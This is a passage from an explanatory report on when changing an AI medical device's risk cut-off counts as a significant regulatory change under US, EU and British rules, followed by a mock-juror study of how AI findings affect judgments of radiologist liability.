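Whether a new threshold creates a new device depends on who changes it, what the manufacturer tested, and what happens to the patients whose scores cross it.

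| Change | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A hospital chooses a cut-off within the range that the manufacturer tested and describes in the instructions | Normal use of the device |
| A hospital chooses a cut-off outside that range | Use outside the instructions, for which the hospital may take on some of the manufacturer's responsibilities |
| A manufacturer changes the default cut-off within limits approved in advance | A planned change that may not need a new assessment |
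| A manufacturer moves a cut-off so that more patients get no clinician review | Probably a significant change, even if the model is the same |

The table is an interpretation of broader rules. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A hospital that makes such a modification takes on the legal duties of a provider.

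In Britain, the MHRA says that assessing whether a change is significant should start with the device's intended purpose and also consider its clinical role, its autonomy, and how much humans oversee it. The type of technical change is not enough to decide. By that reasoning, moving a cut-off from 30 to 32 percent could be minor if it only reorders a radiologist's list, but significant if everyone below the cut-off is sent home.

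Several small changes can also add up to a large one. If a manufacturer raises the lower cut-off from 2 to 5 percent in six steps of half a percentage point, each step looks minor, but patients with a 4 percent risk no longer see a clinician. Participants in the MHRA's workshop wanted manufacturers to track the cumulative effect and define when it requires a new assessment.

PANProfiler's update shows how hard it is to tell which changes are significant. Its manufacturer concluded that the update did not change the product's intended purpose or risk, but coverage rose from about 54 to 81 percent, so far fewer slides would need a laboratory test. Participants at the workshop on laboratory AI agreed that a change is probably significant if it alters clinical outcomes (MHRA). This update could well do that, even if it is an improvement, because it affects whether many patients get another test.

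A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree on changes in advance. For a threshold, the plan could state the permitted range, the local data needed before each change, the highest acceptable rate of missed disease, and when to return to the old value. The plan for Safe Summarisation is similar, and blocks a change if the new version fails its acceptance checks.

British law had no formal provision for such plans when the Airlock ran its tests. The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026 (Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*) that would introduce them, but only for products that an outside body has to assess. General laboratory products such as PANProfiler would be excluded.

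In September 2026, a national commission recommended that new AI models start under close supervision, with fuller authorisation once they have proved safe in real use, and that monitoring continue throughout a device's life (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). The government had not yet responded when the commission published its report. For a three-band scheme, a staged start could mean that clinicians read every clear negative until the error rate is known.

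### What mock jurors think of a missed diagnosis

Clinicians may also worry about how a court would judge a disagreement with the software. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* summarises an experiment on this question by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. The researchers asked 1,334 US adults whether a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer had met the duty of care to the patient. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

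| What participants were told | Found against the radiologist, brain bleed | Found against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 or 56% | 64% |
| AI also found nothing | 50 or 56% | 65% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1 percent of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI found the disease | 73% | 79% |

(2 Minute Medicine is inconsistent about which of the two brain-bleed figures belongs to which group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.)

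Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the disease, although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist unless participants also learned the AI's false omission rate. In another version, learning that half of the AI's positive results were wrong also made participants less likely to side with the patient.

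These results give hospitals a reason to record error rates for the exact software version and cut-offs in use. In the German mammography study, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts. If a woman whose alert was rejected later turned out to have cancer, the rejection could look damning in court. A jury should also know that only about 9 percent of all the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis.

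An error rate can also reassure jurors more than it should, because even a useless program has a low false omission rate when the disease is rare. Jurors would need to know the prevalence, or how many cancers the program finds, to judge whether its agreement with the radiologist is useful evidence.

Participants answered one question after reading a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case as a jury would, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose real cases. But if radiologists expect to be blamed for overruling a positive result, they may recall patients they believe are healthy. This would make clinicians a weaker check on the software, especially for clear positives, where the patient depends on the clinician to stop unnecessary treatment.
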